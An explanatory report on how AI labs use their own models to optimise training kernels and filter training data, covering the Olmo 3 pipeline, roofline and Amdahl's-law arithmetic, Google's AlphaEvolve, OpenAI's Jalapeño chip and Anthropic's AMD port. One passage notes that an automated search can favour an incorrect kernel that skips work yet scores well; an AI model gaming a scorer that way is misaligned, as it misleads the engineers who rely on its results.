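# How AI labs use their own models to write training code and clean training data, and whether it widens their lead

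## Training code, training data and economies of scale

A large language model is a program that learns from text to predict and produce text. Making one takes chips, electricity, an enormous amount of text, and software that trains the model on that text. For most of the field's history, people wrote the software and the rules for cleaning the text themselves. The developers with the strongest models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now use them for a growing share of both jobs. A model may rewrite low-level code to run faster, find the fault that keeps crashing a training run, pick out the web pages worth training on, or write new training text.

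If a strong model makes the next one cheaper to build, the leading labs, which have the strongest models, could pull away from followers, whose best models trail theirs. But the savings may be too small to matter much, or followers may get them too, by reading published research, renting the same models or training on their outputs. Much depends on how much of the work a model speeds up and how much developers spend on that work.

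### From web pages to a finished model

Leading labs publish little about how they make their models, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes almost everything. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and code along with the family of models they describe in *Olmo 3*. The largest model has 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

Most of their text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A raw page is full of markup, menus and scripts, so the first step is text extraction, which keeps only the readable part. This left the team with 252.6 billion documents, most of them useless. They used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, and pages that were too short, too long, full of symbols, repetitive or not in English.

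The next step removed duplicates in three rounds. The first computed a short fingerprint of each document and kept one document per fingerprint, which removed exact copies. The second used fingerprints that are similar when the texts are similar, to catch pages that differ only in a header or footer. The third looked inside documents for passages of 500 bytes or more that appeared repeatedly, mostly boilerplate. It removed 14% of the text but few whole documents.

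| Stage of the Olmo 3 web data | Documents left |
|---|---|
| After text extraction | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty survived. Other teams' pipelines also discard most of their documents. Removing exact copies alone cut *CuraWeb* (2026), a dataset that also draws on Common Crawl, from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

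The step from 9.7 billion to 3.15 billion is a matter of judgement and relies on a quality classifier, a small model that needs little compute and scores documents so that the pipeline can keep or drop them. The Olmo team trained theirs to distinguish good explanations and chat conversations from ordinary web pages, so a high score means roughly that a document resembles the first set. They sorted the web text into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, then repeated the best text rather than applying a single quality cutoff. In one example from the paper, the bottom 40% of a topic is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times. To choose the balance between topics, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures and compared the results.

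A stronger model can take over some of this judging. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its developers made two filters for the data by further training Qwen models, which are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, and training adjusts its parameters to make the correct token more likely. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on 5.5 trillion tokens this way, which took about six weeks on up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. The team ended the stage with 100 billion tokens of richer material, followed by long documents. More than half of the richer material was synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote or rewrote.

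Post-training shapes how the model behaves. The Olmo team trained the model first on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when its answer passes a check. Post-training took about 9 days, compared with 47 days for everything before it. At $2 per chip-hour, the 56 days cost $2.75 million. That excludes the cost of developing the training recipe, most of which the team worked out on smaller models.

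### Kernels and the hardware limit

Labs train models on accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on an accelerator. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (Yu, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models spend most of their running time on matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which a model relates each token to the others). The survey also states that the quality of the kernels often affects a system's speed and cost more than the chip's peak speed does.

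A matrix is a grid of numbers. To compute each number in the product of matrices A and B, a computer multiplies the numbers in a row of A by the matching numbers in a column of B and adds up the results. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, but the two matrices and their product together occupy only about 100 million bytes.

The grids are stored in a large memory beside the processor, which has to fetch the numbers before it can use them. MLC's *What Makes a Kernel Fast*, a chapter on programming these chips, gives round figures for Nvidia's B200 of about 2,000 trillion operations a second and 8 trillion bytes a second from the large memory. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that a kernel has to do about 250 operations for every byte it fetches to keep the arithmetic units from waiting for data.

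A poorly written kernel does far worse than that. If it fetched both numbers again for every multiplication, it would do one multiplication and one addition for every 4 bytes fetched, or half an operation per byte. The chip would run at 0.2% of its peak speed.

Kernels reduce this problem by reusing data they have already loaded. The kernel divides the output into square tiles and works on one at a time. It loads a strip of A and a strip of B into the processor's small, very fast memory and uses each number many times before discarding it. With tiles of 16 by 16 and strips 64 numbers deep, the kernel does 32,768 operations on 4,096 bytes by MLC's count, or 8 per byte. Tiles of 64 by 64 give 32 per byte. On the B200 figures, those ratios would allow about 3% and 13% of peak speed. Larger tiles would allow more, but the fast memory limits their size, so good kernels also need other techniques,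 such as sharing data between neighbouring tiles through an intermediate cache.

The rule behind these numbers is the hardware limit, which engineers call the roofline:

attainable speed ≤ the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Knowing how close a kernel already runs to its limit helps in judging claims about speedups. A kernel at 80% of its limit can become at most 1.25 times faster unless someone changes the method. A kernel at 5% can become twenty times faster, so a twentyfold gain may only mean that the original code was slow.

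Getting close to the limit is slow, expert work. The programmer picks tile sizes and number formats, loads the next tile while the chip computes the current one, and merges neighbouring operations so that intermediate results stay in fast memory. Yu and colleagues point out that the resulting code often suits one chip and one kind of workload, and much of the work has to be repeated for the next chip. The problem suits a model because it can write a version, check it against known answers, time it and try again.

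Whole training runs also have room for improvement. Ettinger and colleagues used about 41% of their chips' peak arithmetic speed when training the larger model, even with custom attention kernels. Better kernels could recover part of the other 59%, but not all of it, because chips also spend time exchanging data with one another and on operations limited by memory bandwidth.

### From a faster part to a faster whole

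Speeding up one kernel speeds up training only as far as training depends on that kernel. Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the amount:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of total time the improved part took before the change, and s is how many times faster that part became. Suppose a kernel takes 20% of training time and a model makes it 1.25 times faster. Then p is 0.2, s is 1.25, and training overall becomes about 1.04 times faster. Even a very large s does not help much when p is small. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design with AI, gives the example of a stage that takes 20% of a project and becomes 20 times faster, which makes the whole project 1.235 times faster. If the stage took no time at all, the project would be 1.25 times faster.

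The same arithmetic applies to the people who build models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides their work into engineering (writing code, running infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting them). It predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as Claude, the company's model, writes it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists long training runs among the things that could slow progress even when AI does the research. A run like Olmo 3's takes weeks, however quickly the team writes its code.

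Labs can raise the limit that the law sets on overall speedup. If models also take over testing and debugging, p grows, because models then speed up a larger share of the work. Stages can also overlap, so that checking begins before the code is finished.

### Compute multipliers and effective compute

Faster kernels and better data both reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, so labs often measure both by the factor of that reduction, called a compute multiplier. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the idea in a video for investors that the programmer Willison (2026) transcribed. If a model takes 100 units of compute to train, a 4x multiplier lets the lab train it with 25, or use all 100 to train a model that would earlier have needed 400.

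Effective compute is physical computing capacity times all the multipliers in use, so the lab in Brown's example has 100 units of physical compute and 400 of effective compute. The 4% speedup from the kernel above would be a multiplier of 1.04x. Data may matter more. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls several-fold each year, and *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, suggests that most of this gain might come from better data rather than better algorithms, though it admits that the evidence is thin.

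A single multiplier also leaves out scale, because an improvement can be worth more in a large training run than in a small one. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives an invented example in which a method worth 2x in a tiny run might be worth 1,000x in a run ten billion times larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured a far more modest effect when it compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3x in a very small run and 26x in one thirty times larger. Such improvements favour whoever has the most chips, even if everyone knows about them. They also make multipliers hard to verify, since a lab usually tests an idea on small models and has to guess how well it will work on a big one.

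Brown also says that each multiplier adds to the effect of those before it. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments in which combined improvements sometimes yielded less than the product of their separate effects.

### Scale, learning and feedback

Discussions of AI labs' advantages often run together three mechanisms that work quite differently.

Searching for faster code brings economies of scale because the cost of the search is fixed, while the saving grows with the developer's computing bill. Suppose a search costs $1 million and cuts the bill by 1%. A developer with a $10 billion bill saves $100 million, a hundred times the cost of the search. A developer with a $100 million bill saves $1 million and only breaks even, and one with a smaller bill loses money. The break-even bill is the cost of the search divided by the fraction of the bill it saves.

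At least one lab has a bill near the top of that range. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of it went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Saving 1% of the total would be worth $89 million over those six months, compared with $27,500 for Olmo 3's $2.75 million bill. The same search would have had to cut Olmo 3's bill by 36% to pay for itself.

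So the larger developer will make searches that the smaller one cannot justify. One search adds very little to its lead, because it makes the developer's computing permanently cheaper by only 1%. A hundred such savings, each taking 1% off what remained, would cut a bill by 63%. But if AI brings the cost of the search down from $1 million to $10,000, the break-even bill falls from $100 million to $1 million, which is low enough for a project of Olmo 3's size to justify the search.

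Learning by doing means that a developer's costs fall as it gains experience, so its past work matters directly and its current spending only indirectly. The Olmo team lost at least a day of its reinforcement learning run to unstable systems. It also trained several versions at each post-training step to find good settings because, as Ettinger and colleagues explain, there is less theory to guide the choice than in pretraining. A team on its tenth such run would presumably waste less. In Willison's transcript, Brown says that each family of chips needs its own software, which is difficult and expensive to build, and that Anthropic has become very good at building it after years of practice. Such an advantage lasts only while the experience is hard to get in other ways, so it shrinks when experienced people change employers or when a model can do on its first attempt what used to take years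 of practice.

Feedback means that each better model makes the next one cheaper or faster to build. The end point would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Anthropic says its models do not yet do this fully on their own.

Feedback is the only one of the three in which gains produce further gains, but that does not guarantee that progress accelerates. Suppose one generation of a model cuts the cost of building the next by 10%. If each later generation finds only half as large a saving as the last, the total saving levels off at about 19%. If every generation finds another 10%, the cost halves within seven generations. In economists' models of AI research, the loop speeds up if the returns to research effort are above 1 and dies out if they are below 1. Epoch AI reports that existing estimates lie on both sides of 1.

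A single case can involve more than one of these mechanisms. Google used AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on its Gemini models, to speed up the training of Gemini. Scale played a part because Google's computing bill is so large that even a small saving was worth having. Feedback did too, because a Gemini model found the saving, but the feedback is weak unless the cheaper training leads to a model that finds more savings.

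## Google's AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve improves a computer program by having language models edit it many times, running each new version and building on the ones that score well. Google DeepMind announced it on 14 May 2025. By then, Google had been using one of the system's discoveries in its data centres for more than a year. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe what the system changed at Google, what they compared each result with and how they checked it. Leading labs rarely give that much detail about using their models to build the next ones.

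### How the search works

An engineer starts by supplying a working program and a scorer. The program can be very crude, with comments marking the parts that the models may change. The scorer is code that runs any candidate program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. For a kernel, the score might be its speed on a real chip.

The system then repeats the same cycle, often thousands of times:

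1. It draws a program from its database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores, some instructions and any background the engineer has added, such as a research paper.
3. A Gemini model replies with edits, each giving a passage of code and the text that should replace it.
4. The system applies the edits and runs the scorer on the new program.
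5. It records the new program and its score in the database.

In the 2025 work, AlphaEvolve used two models to edit code. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast enough to generate many candidates, while the slower but stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produced a better one.

AlphaEvolve keeps a variety of programs in its database, because if it kept only the best one so far, every new candidate would be a variation on one idea and the search could get stuck. It borrows two older methods to do this. One lets several populations of programs develop separately. The other keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one, even when their scores differ. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption code, programs must still be correct and score highly to go back into the database.

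Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve's design one at a time on two mathematical problems to see which mattered. Results got worse when every edit started from the original program, when the prompts left out the background material, and, on the one problem where they tried it, when they used only a small model. FunSearch, the lab's earlier system from 2023, gained nothing from larger models and needed millions of model outputs, whereas AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. A lab with a stronger model should therefore get more out of this kind of search, which is one way an existing lead can grow.

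### Why the scorer has to be fast and reliable

AlphaEvolve's improvements build on one another, so each round of editing and scoring has to be fast. One of the system's mathematical discoveries took 15 successive changes to the starting program. If scoring each change had taken a day, the discovery would have taken at least 15 days, even if every edit had succeeded. AlphaEvolve saves time by giving each candidate a small, quick test first and running the full tests only on those that pass. It also scores many candidates at once.

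Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 compute-hours to score one candidate. That is plenty for timing a kernel, but training a large model takes far more. Olmo 3, for example, took about 1.4 million chip-hours. So AlphaEvolve cannot test changes to a model's design or training data by training a full-size model for each version. It could train small models instead, but their results may not hold for large ones.

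The scorer must also catch errors, because the search favours any program that scores well, including incorrect ones. If it timed kernels without checking their answers, the highest score might go to one that skips half the multiplications. Alexander Novikov told VentureBeat that the team concentrates on problems where a computer can verify that a solution is valid and measure how good it is. In two of its projects at Google, the team also let the models change only code that could not make the result wrong.

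### What it changed at Google

The 2025 results covered four parts of Google's computing.

| Part | What the search changed | Compared with | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini training | Rule for choosing tile sizes in a matrix-multiplication kernel | Rule written by experts | Kernel 23% faster, training time 1% shorter |
| Data centres | Rule for choosing a machine for each job | Rule then in use | 0.7% of computing resources recovered |
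| Attention on GPUs | Code generated by a compiler | The compiler's own optimised code | Kernel up to 32.5% faster |
| TPU design | Description of an arithmetic circuit | Heavily optimised existing design | Unneeded bits removed, no figure given |

The best tile size for a matrix-multiplication kernel depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory and the other operations merged into the kernel. Engineers could test many sizes whenever the shapes change, but that interrupts research. They could instead write a general rule that picks a good size for any shape, but this takes a lot of time and deep knowledge of the chip.

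AlphaEvolve searched for a better general rule. The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users and ran the search on half of them, timing each candidate on real TPUs. They used the other half to test whether the winning rule also worked on shapes outside the search. A bad rule could slow the kernel but not make its answers wrong, because the rule decided only how to divide the work. Google now uses the winning rule to train Gemini.

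No kernel can run faster than its hardware allows, so a 23% speedup means the kernel was running at no more than about 81% of its hardware limit under the experts' rule. That rule left a fair amount of room for improvement, but it was not a weak baseline.

The Gemini kernel does the same arithmetic as before but divides it up differently, so The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, is wrong to credit the 1% saving to a better multiplication algorithm. AlphaEvolve did find such an algorithm, but that is a separate result. The algorithm, its best-known mathematical discovery, multiplies two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. It may have little practical use. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, points out in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) that it can require complex multiplications even when the matrices contain only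 ordinary numbers, and each of those takes three ordinary multiplications.

**Data-centre scheduling.** Google's Borg system assigns jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory cannot take more jobs even if half its processor cores are idle, so the idle cores go to waste. AlphaEvolve looked for a better way to rank the machines that have room for a job, and found a short formula:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

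Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal, so the formula favours machines on which the job would take the same share of both.

A job might need 4 cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free, it would take half of each, for a score of −3. On a machine with 5 cores and 64 gigabytes free, it would take 80% of the cores and 25% of the memory, for a score of about −4.6. Borg would choose the first machine. The second would be left with one core and 48 gigabytes, a combination that suits few jobs.

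The team developed the formula in a simulator that replayed past workloads, tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then deployed it in all of Google's data centres. Measurements after deployment matched the simulation. This is the best-supported of the four results, because Google measured the benefit in normal operation across the whole system. How much it helps Gemini is less clear, because the formula covers processors and memory but not accelerators.

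For the attention kernel, the models edited code that a compiler (a program that turns human-written code into chip instructions) had already optimised. Engineers rarely edit such code by hand. The team compared each candidate's output with the original's on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. Steps before and after the kernel also became 15% faster. But the kernel belonged to a model that served users on GPUs, so the gain did not make Gemini's pretraining cheaper.

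AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google's chip designers checked the change and added it to an upcoming TPU. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that software used later in the design process found the same saving independently. The chip would probably have had this improvement without AlphaEvolve.

All these figures come from Google. Davis found the infrastructure results impressive but wrote that Google had published too little for a proper evaluation. Outside tests have not provided one either. *JAXBench* (2026), a public benchmark for automated tuning of TPU kernels, left testing AlphaEvolve for future work.

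### Working backwards from the 1% saving

Google does not publish how much of Gemini's training time the improved kernel takes up, but Amdahl's law gives an estimate. In terms of time saved, the law is:

share of total time saved = p × (1 − 1/s)

The share saved is 0.01 and s is 1.23, so 1 − 1/s is about 0.187. Dividing 0.01 by 0.187 gives a p of about 0.053, so the kernel took roughly 5% of training time before the change.

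The estimate is rough. If "23% faster" means that the kernel's running time fell by 23%, the kernel's share is closer to 4%. Rounding matters more, because a reported saving of 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which would put the share between about 3% and 8%.

On the central estimate, cutting the kernel's running time to zero would shorten training by only about 5%. Further speedups of the same kernel would also save less each time. The kernel now takes about 4.4% of a slightly shorter training run, so another 23% speedup would save about 0.8%.

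To cut training time by 10% with speedups of this size, Google would need to find them in code that accounts for more than half of that time. This is conceivable because matrix multiplication and attention take up most of a language model's running time. But the other kernels would need as much room for improvement as this one had, and the team chose this one deliberately. Novikov told VentureBeat that they look for critical pieces where a speedup will have the most impact.

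Improving a compiler can reach more of the code at once, because a better optimisation rule can speed up every program compiled with it. *Magellan* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for new compiler optimisation rules, including for problems from XLA, the compiler Google uses for its AI models. The gain in each program may be small, but p could be much larger than 5%.

### Google's use of AlphaEvolve in 2026

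A year after the announcement, Google DeepMind reported in a post also titled *AlphaEvolve* (2026) that the system had gone from pilot tests to being a core component of Google's infrastructure. Engineers now regularly use it to help design the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, the lab's chief scientist, described one circuit it proposed as counterintuitive but efficient enough to go straight into the chips. The company did not say how much area or power the circuit saves.

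The post does give figures for other systems. AlphaEvolve improved how Google's Spanner database reorganises stored data, reducing the extra writing involved by 20%. It also suggested compiler strategies that cut the storage space software takes up by nearly 9%. In two days, it found better rules for deciding which data to remove from a cache (a small, fast memory), a job that had previously taken people months.

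None of these figures measures the cost of training Gemini, and the post does not update the 1%. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025), which introduced the system to potential customers in December 2025, still gave the original 23% and 1%. Google may have made further savings since then without publishing them, as labs have good reason to keep such details private.

### Selling the tool

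Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026, after a preview for selected users. The customer supplies a starting program, and Google's service sends back edited versions. The customer then scores these versions on its own machines and returns the scores to Google (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

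Klarna, a payments company, reported doubling the speed of one of its largest training pipelines while improving the quality of the model. The search tried nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks. The doubling is hard to compare with Google's 1% because Klarna's figure covers a whole pipeline that may have started far from its hardware limit, while Google's comes from one kernel that experts had already tuned.

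Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States used AlphaEvolve to tune kernels for the AMD GPUs in its Frontier supercomputer. The laboratory called the work an encouraging first step but did not report a speedup. The work still shows that developers can use AlphaEvolve on chips that Google did not design.

Google no longer has AlphaEvolve to itself, but it had a long head start, since it began using the scheduling formula more than two years before the tool went on general sale. The published method spread much faster. Davis noted that an open version, OpenEvolve, was available by 2 June 2025, less than three weeks after the announcement. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems.

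Google still keeps the results of its own searches. A rule for choosing tile sizes on TPUs is of little use to a lab that trains on Nvidia chips, so that lab would have to run its own search. It could pay to use AlphaEvolve, but it would then have to send Google the code it wanted to improve. A direct competitor may not want to share its most valuable training code. None of the customers that Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote is a leading developer of language models.

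Google also earns money when other companies use its chips and cloud services, which gives it a reason to share such tools. Its *MaxKernel*, an agent that writes and tunes TPU kernels, is free, though running it requires access to Google's cloud and TPUs. For such a company, the income from sharing a tool can outweigh the advantage of keeping it secret, especially once others have copied the basic method.

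### Whether a 1% saving matters

The Algorithmic Bridge called the 0.7% and 1% figures "ok" but too small to matter in a broad view of where AI is going. The normal pace of progress supports that view. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold in a year, a 1% saving equals a little over three days of ordinary progress. On its own, the new kernel rule barely changes Google's position relative to other labs.

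Small savings can add up, and Google has shown that it can make small improvements in very large numbers. *ECO* describes another Google system, which finds inefficient code in heavily used programs, rewrites it, tests the result and monitors its performance after release. The system has made more than 6,400 changes, averaging about four lines each. But the number of changes does not measure their combined savings, and these were changes to Google's software in general. No comparable count exists for Gemini's training code.

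The reply also depends on the savings being easy to find. Google DeepMind wrote in its original announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), that the system cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Novikov and colleagues put the expert effort at several months. Neither figure shows how long people spent choosing the problem, building the scorer and setting up the search.

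That preparation can be substantial. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, experts worked over many months to find the constraints and rewards that would steer it towards valid solutions. A kernel is probably easier, since its purpose is clear and engineers can time how fast it runs. They can also reuse much of the set-up for the next chip. Davis asked Google to publish the staff time, the computing used and the number of failed attempts, which would show how much effort was needed, but Google's later announcements do not include these figures.

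Even on pessimistic assumptions, the computing cost looks affordable for a large lab. Scoring 1,000 candidates at 100 chip-hours each would cost $200,000 at $2 per chip-hour, and timing a kernel should take far less than 100 chip-hours. A 1% saving would cover the cost for any developer that spends more than $20 million on training.

The engineering time saved may be worth more to Google than the 1% cut in training time. Kernel engineers are scarce, and one who doesn't have to spend three months tuning tile sizes can work on problems that no automatic scorer can handle. Having the new rule three months earlier saves only 1% of three months' training.

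These gains do not necessarily lead to better models. Novikov and colleagues called them "moderate" and wrote that each round of improvement took months. Making training 1% cheaper does not make Gemini noticeably stronger, so it does little to improve AlphaEvolve's next search. The researchers saw more promise in training future Gemini models on the results of AlphaEvolve's searches, so that the models learn to reach such solutions with less searching. At the time, they suggested this as later work.

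Google has since made much larger claims. Koray Kavukcuoglu, head of Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's recent progress and faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI systems that help researchers design, train and debug their successors. Faisal adds in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs without people.

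Google's release of four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November 2026 is weak evidence of faster development. The models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a lab can develop such versions together and release them one after another. If AI sped up the work as much as Kavukcuoglu suggests, most of the gain must have come from tasks other than tuning this kernel, which could never have shortened training by much more than 5%.

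## Moving models to new chips: OpenAI's Jalapeño and Anthropic's use of AMD

AlphaEvolve saved Google 1% of Gemini's training time by tuning a kernel that already worked. A lab that moves its models to an unfamiliar chip may have no working kernels for it, and writing them has usually taken specialists months. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that their own models had done much of this work quickly. If porting (moving software to a different chip) becomes quick and easy, a lab can buy whichever chips are cheapest or available, even if it has no software for them yet.

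### Why a new chip takes months

Both labs' reports concern inference, or running a finished model to answer requests. Inference has two phases. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, and the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast this goes. In the second, decode, the model produces the answer one token at a time. Memory bandwidth matters more here because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token. The same operation often needs a different kernel in each phase.

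Large models also run on many chips at once, so their kernels have to pass intermediate results between chips, preferably while the chips are doing other calculations.

The best way to do all this differs from chip to chip, even within one company's range. AMD's MI355X runs threads (parallel streams of instructions) in groups of 64, while its successor, the MI455X, uses groups of 32. The two chips have completely different instruction sets, so AMD needs separate kernels for each, as Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) explain in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Nvidia changed much less between its last two generations.

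New model designs add work even on a familiar chip. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model from April 2026, has 256 experts to choose from and alternates between three types of attention. According to AMD, each of these design choices breaks an assumption in the standard code for training large models.

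Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of infrastructure, said at an AMD conference in July 2026 that expert engineers spend "an enormous amount of time" optimising kernels and adapting new models to different hardware (*Advancing AI 2026*, 2026, transcript). Programmers have already done years of this work for Nvidia's chips on CUDA, the company's programming platform, and a customer who leaves Nvidia has to replace that work. *How AMD and Anthropic plan to build an AI factory* (Liang, 2026) counts this software, along with the speed of the chips, as a source of Nvidia's power.

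### AI-written kernels on Jalapeño

Jalapeño is OpenAI's first chip, and it is only for inference. OpenAI (2026) unveiled it in June with its partner Broadcom, a chip company, and said it took nine months to get from the first design to final plans for the factory. OpenAI's models helped with the design. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a second SemiAnalysis article, count about 16 months from when the first team members were hired. They also report that, by OpenAI's figures, AI reduced the space taken up by the chip's matrix units by 10% and its vector units by 8%.

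OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (August 2026) describes how the company's engineers programmed the chip using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a model called GPT-Astra. Within two months, they had three open-weight models that were not in the original production plan running at high performance. OpenAI does not say how long this would have taken without Codex.

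The company also compared AI-written code with its experts' code on selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks of GPT-OSS, its own open-weight model. The AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster. OpenAI cautions that these figures apply to the blocks and not to the full model. It does not say how it selected the blocks or what share of the running time they took. If they took half, the whole model would run about 1.2 to 1.3 times faster, by Amdahl's law.

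A block that became 1.8 times faster had been running at no more than 56% of its hardware limit, unless the AI used a different method. The Gemini kernel that AlphaEvolve improved may have been running at up to 81% of its limit. Running far below the limit is unsurprising on a new chip. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI's team had worked with the physical chip for only about three months, and the chip's throughput at some settings then more than doubled in less than two weeks. The experts might have closed some of the gap themselves with more time.

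OpenAI designed Jalapeño so that AI could program it. Each group of cores has its own nearby slice of memory. The programmer decides which data goes in which slice, when data moves between cores, and when the cores wait for one another. These are clear choices that a model can test one at a time.

Shan and colleagues point out that the chip is harder for people to program because its cores depend on fetching data into a cache shortly before they use it, and the best timing is difficult to work out. They think OpenAI designed the hardware for the highest attainable speed and relied on Codex to find the kernels that reach it. A company that expected people to write all the kernels might have chosen a simpler, slower chip.

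The kernels are detailed, and some are about 3,000 lines long. Engineers guided the early work, and a larger internal version of Codex later took over more of it. OpenAI had no kernels for DeepSeek R1's type of attention until it ran SemiAnalysis's benchmark. Codex then wrote them without help from the company's kernel engineers. The team can also test ideas without a real chip, using a simulator that predicts the chip's measured performance to within 5%.

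On three open-weight models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at its peak as the Nvidia systems OpenAI chose for comparison. These gains reflect both the chip and the kernels, so they don't show how much Codex contributed.

Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's lab and confirmed that the models scored as well on a maths test as they do on Nvidia chips. This is evidence that the new kernels compute correctly. But OpenAI supplied all the figures, and the models were not the newest ones. The test used single prompts of about 8,000 tokens, which are easier to handle than an agent's long sessions. Jalapeño also has little track record in service. OpenAI planned to begin deploying it by the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the production to come in late 2027.

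### Claude on AMD chips

Anthropic already ran Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon when it began testing AMD's MI355X in 2026. Tom Brown said at AMD's July conference that one engineer connected Claude to a rack on loan from AMD, asked it to get the machine working and left it running over the weekend. The performance of Anthropic's leading model on the rack kept rising during that time. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said her team had heard that Anthropic did not need any help.

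Brown made a stronger claim in the company's November video for investors. According to the transcript in Willison's *Anthropic's IPO roadshow video* (2026), moving to a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers months. This time Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models, had Claude running on AMD chips in three days with "basically no human intervention". Mythos Preview ported or wrote almost all the kernels.

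*Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports that the port covered only prompt processing (the prefill phase) for one model. Sina's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) adds that the model was internal and that it reached usable performance, which could still be well short of what the chip can do.

Anthropic has not disclosed how fast the model ran, how close the kernels came to the hardware limit or how the result compared with its other chips. It also has not said how it checked the output, how much computing power Mythos used or how much work its engineers did afterwards. The three days may be the time taken to build a working prototype, whereas the earlier figure, which Downing gives as up to 12 months, may include making a system ready for customers.

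That last stage can be difficult. In July, Shan and colleagues found that AMD's public software had improved greatly on single machines but was less reliable when a model ran across several. In one set-up, DeepSeek R1's score on a maths test fell from about 94% to 80% when the system handled 64 requests at once, but not at other loads. A more serious version of the fault, since fixed, had produced fluent but wrong answers. A weekend of testing could easily miss an error that appears only at one load.

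Mythos also had existing code to work from. AMD publishes its compiler and most of its kernels, and Anthropic's versions of Claude for three other chip families could serve as references. A port to a chip without public software, like Jalapeño, would probably take longer.

Anthropic will also have to repeat some of the work, because the AMD chips it plans to deploy are the MI455X, which has a different instruction set. It plans to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of them, according to AMD (2026).

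### Running models and training them

Neither case shows that AI can move training to a new chip as quickly. Jalapeño is not meant for training, so OpenAI remains highly dependent on Nvidia and other suppliers, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*. Anthropic says it trains and serves Claude on all four chip families, but it has not said how much training it does on AMD chips or who wrote the software for that training.

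Training needs kernels that inference does not. After the model predicts a token, the system works backwards through every layer to calculate how to adjust the parameters. The chips then combine their adjustments at every step. A fault that would spoil one answer during inference can ruin weeks of training.

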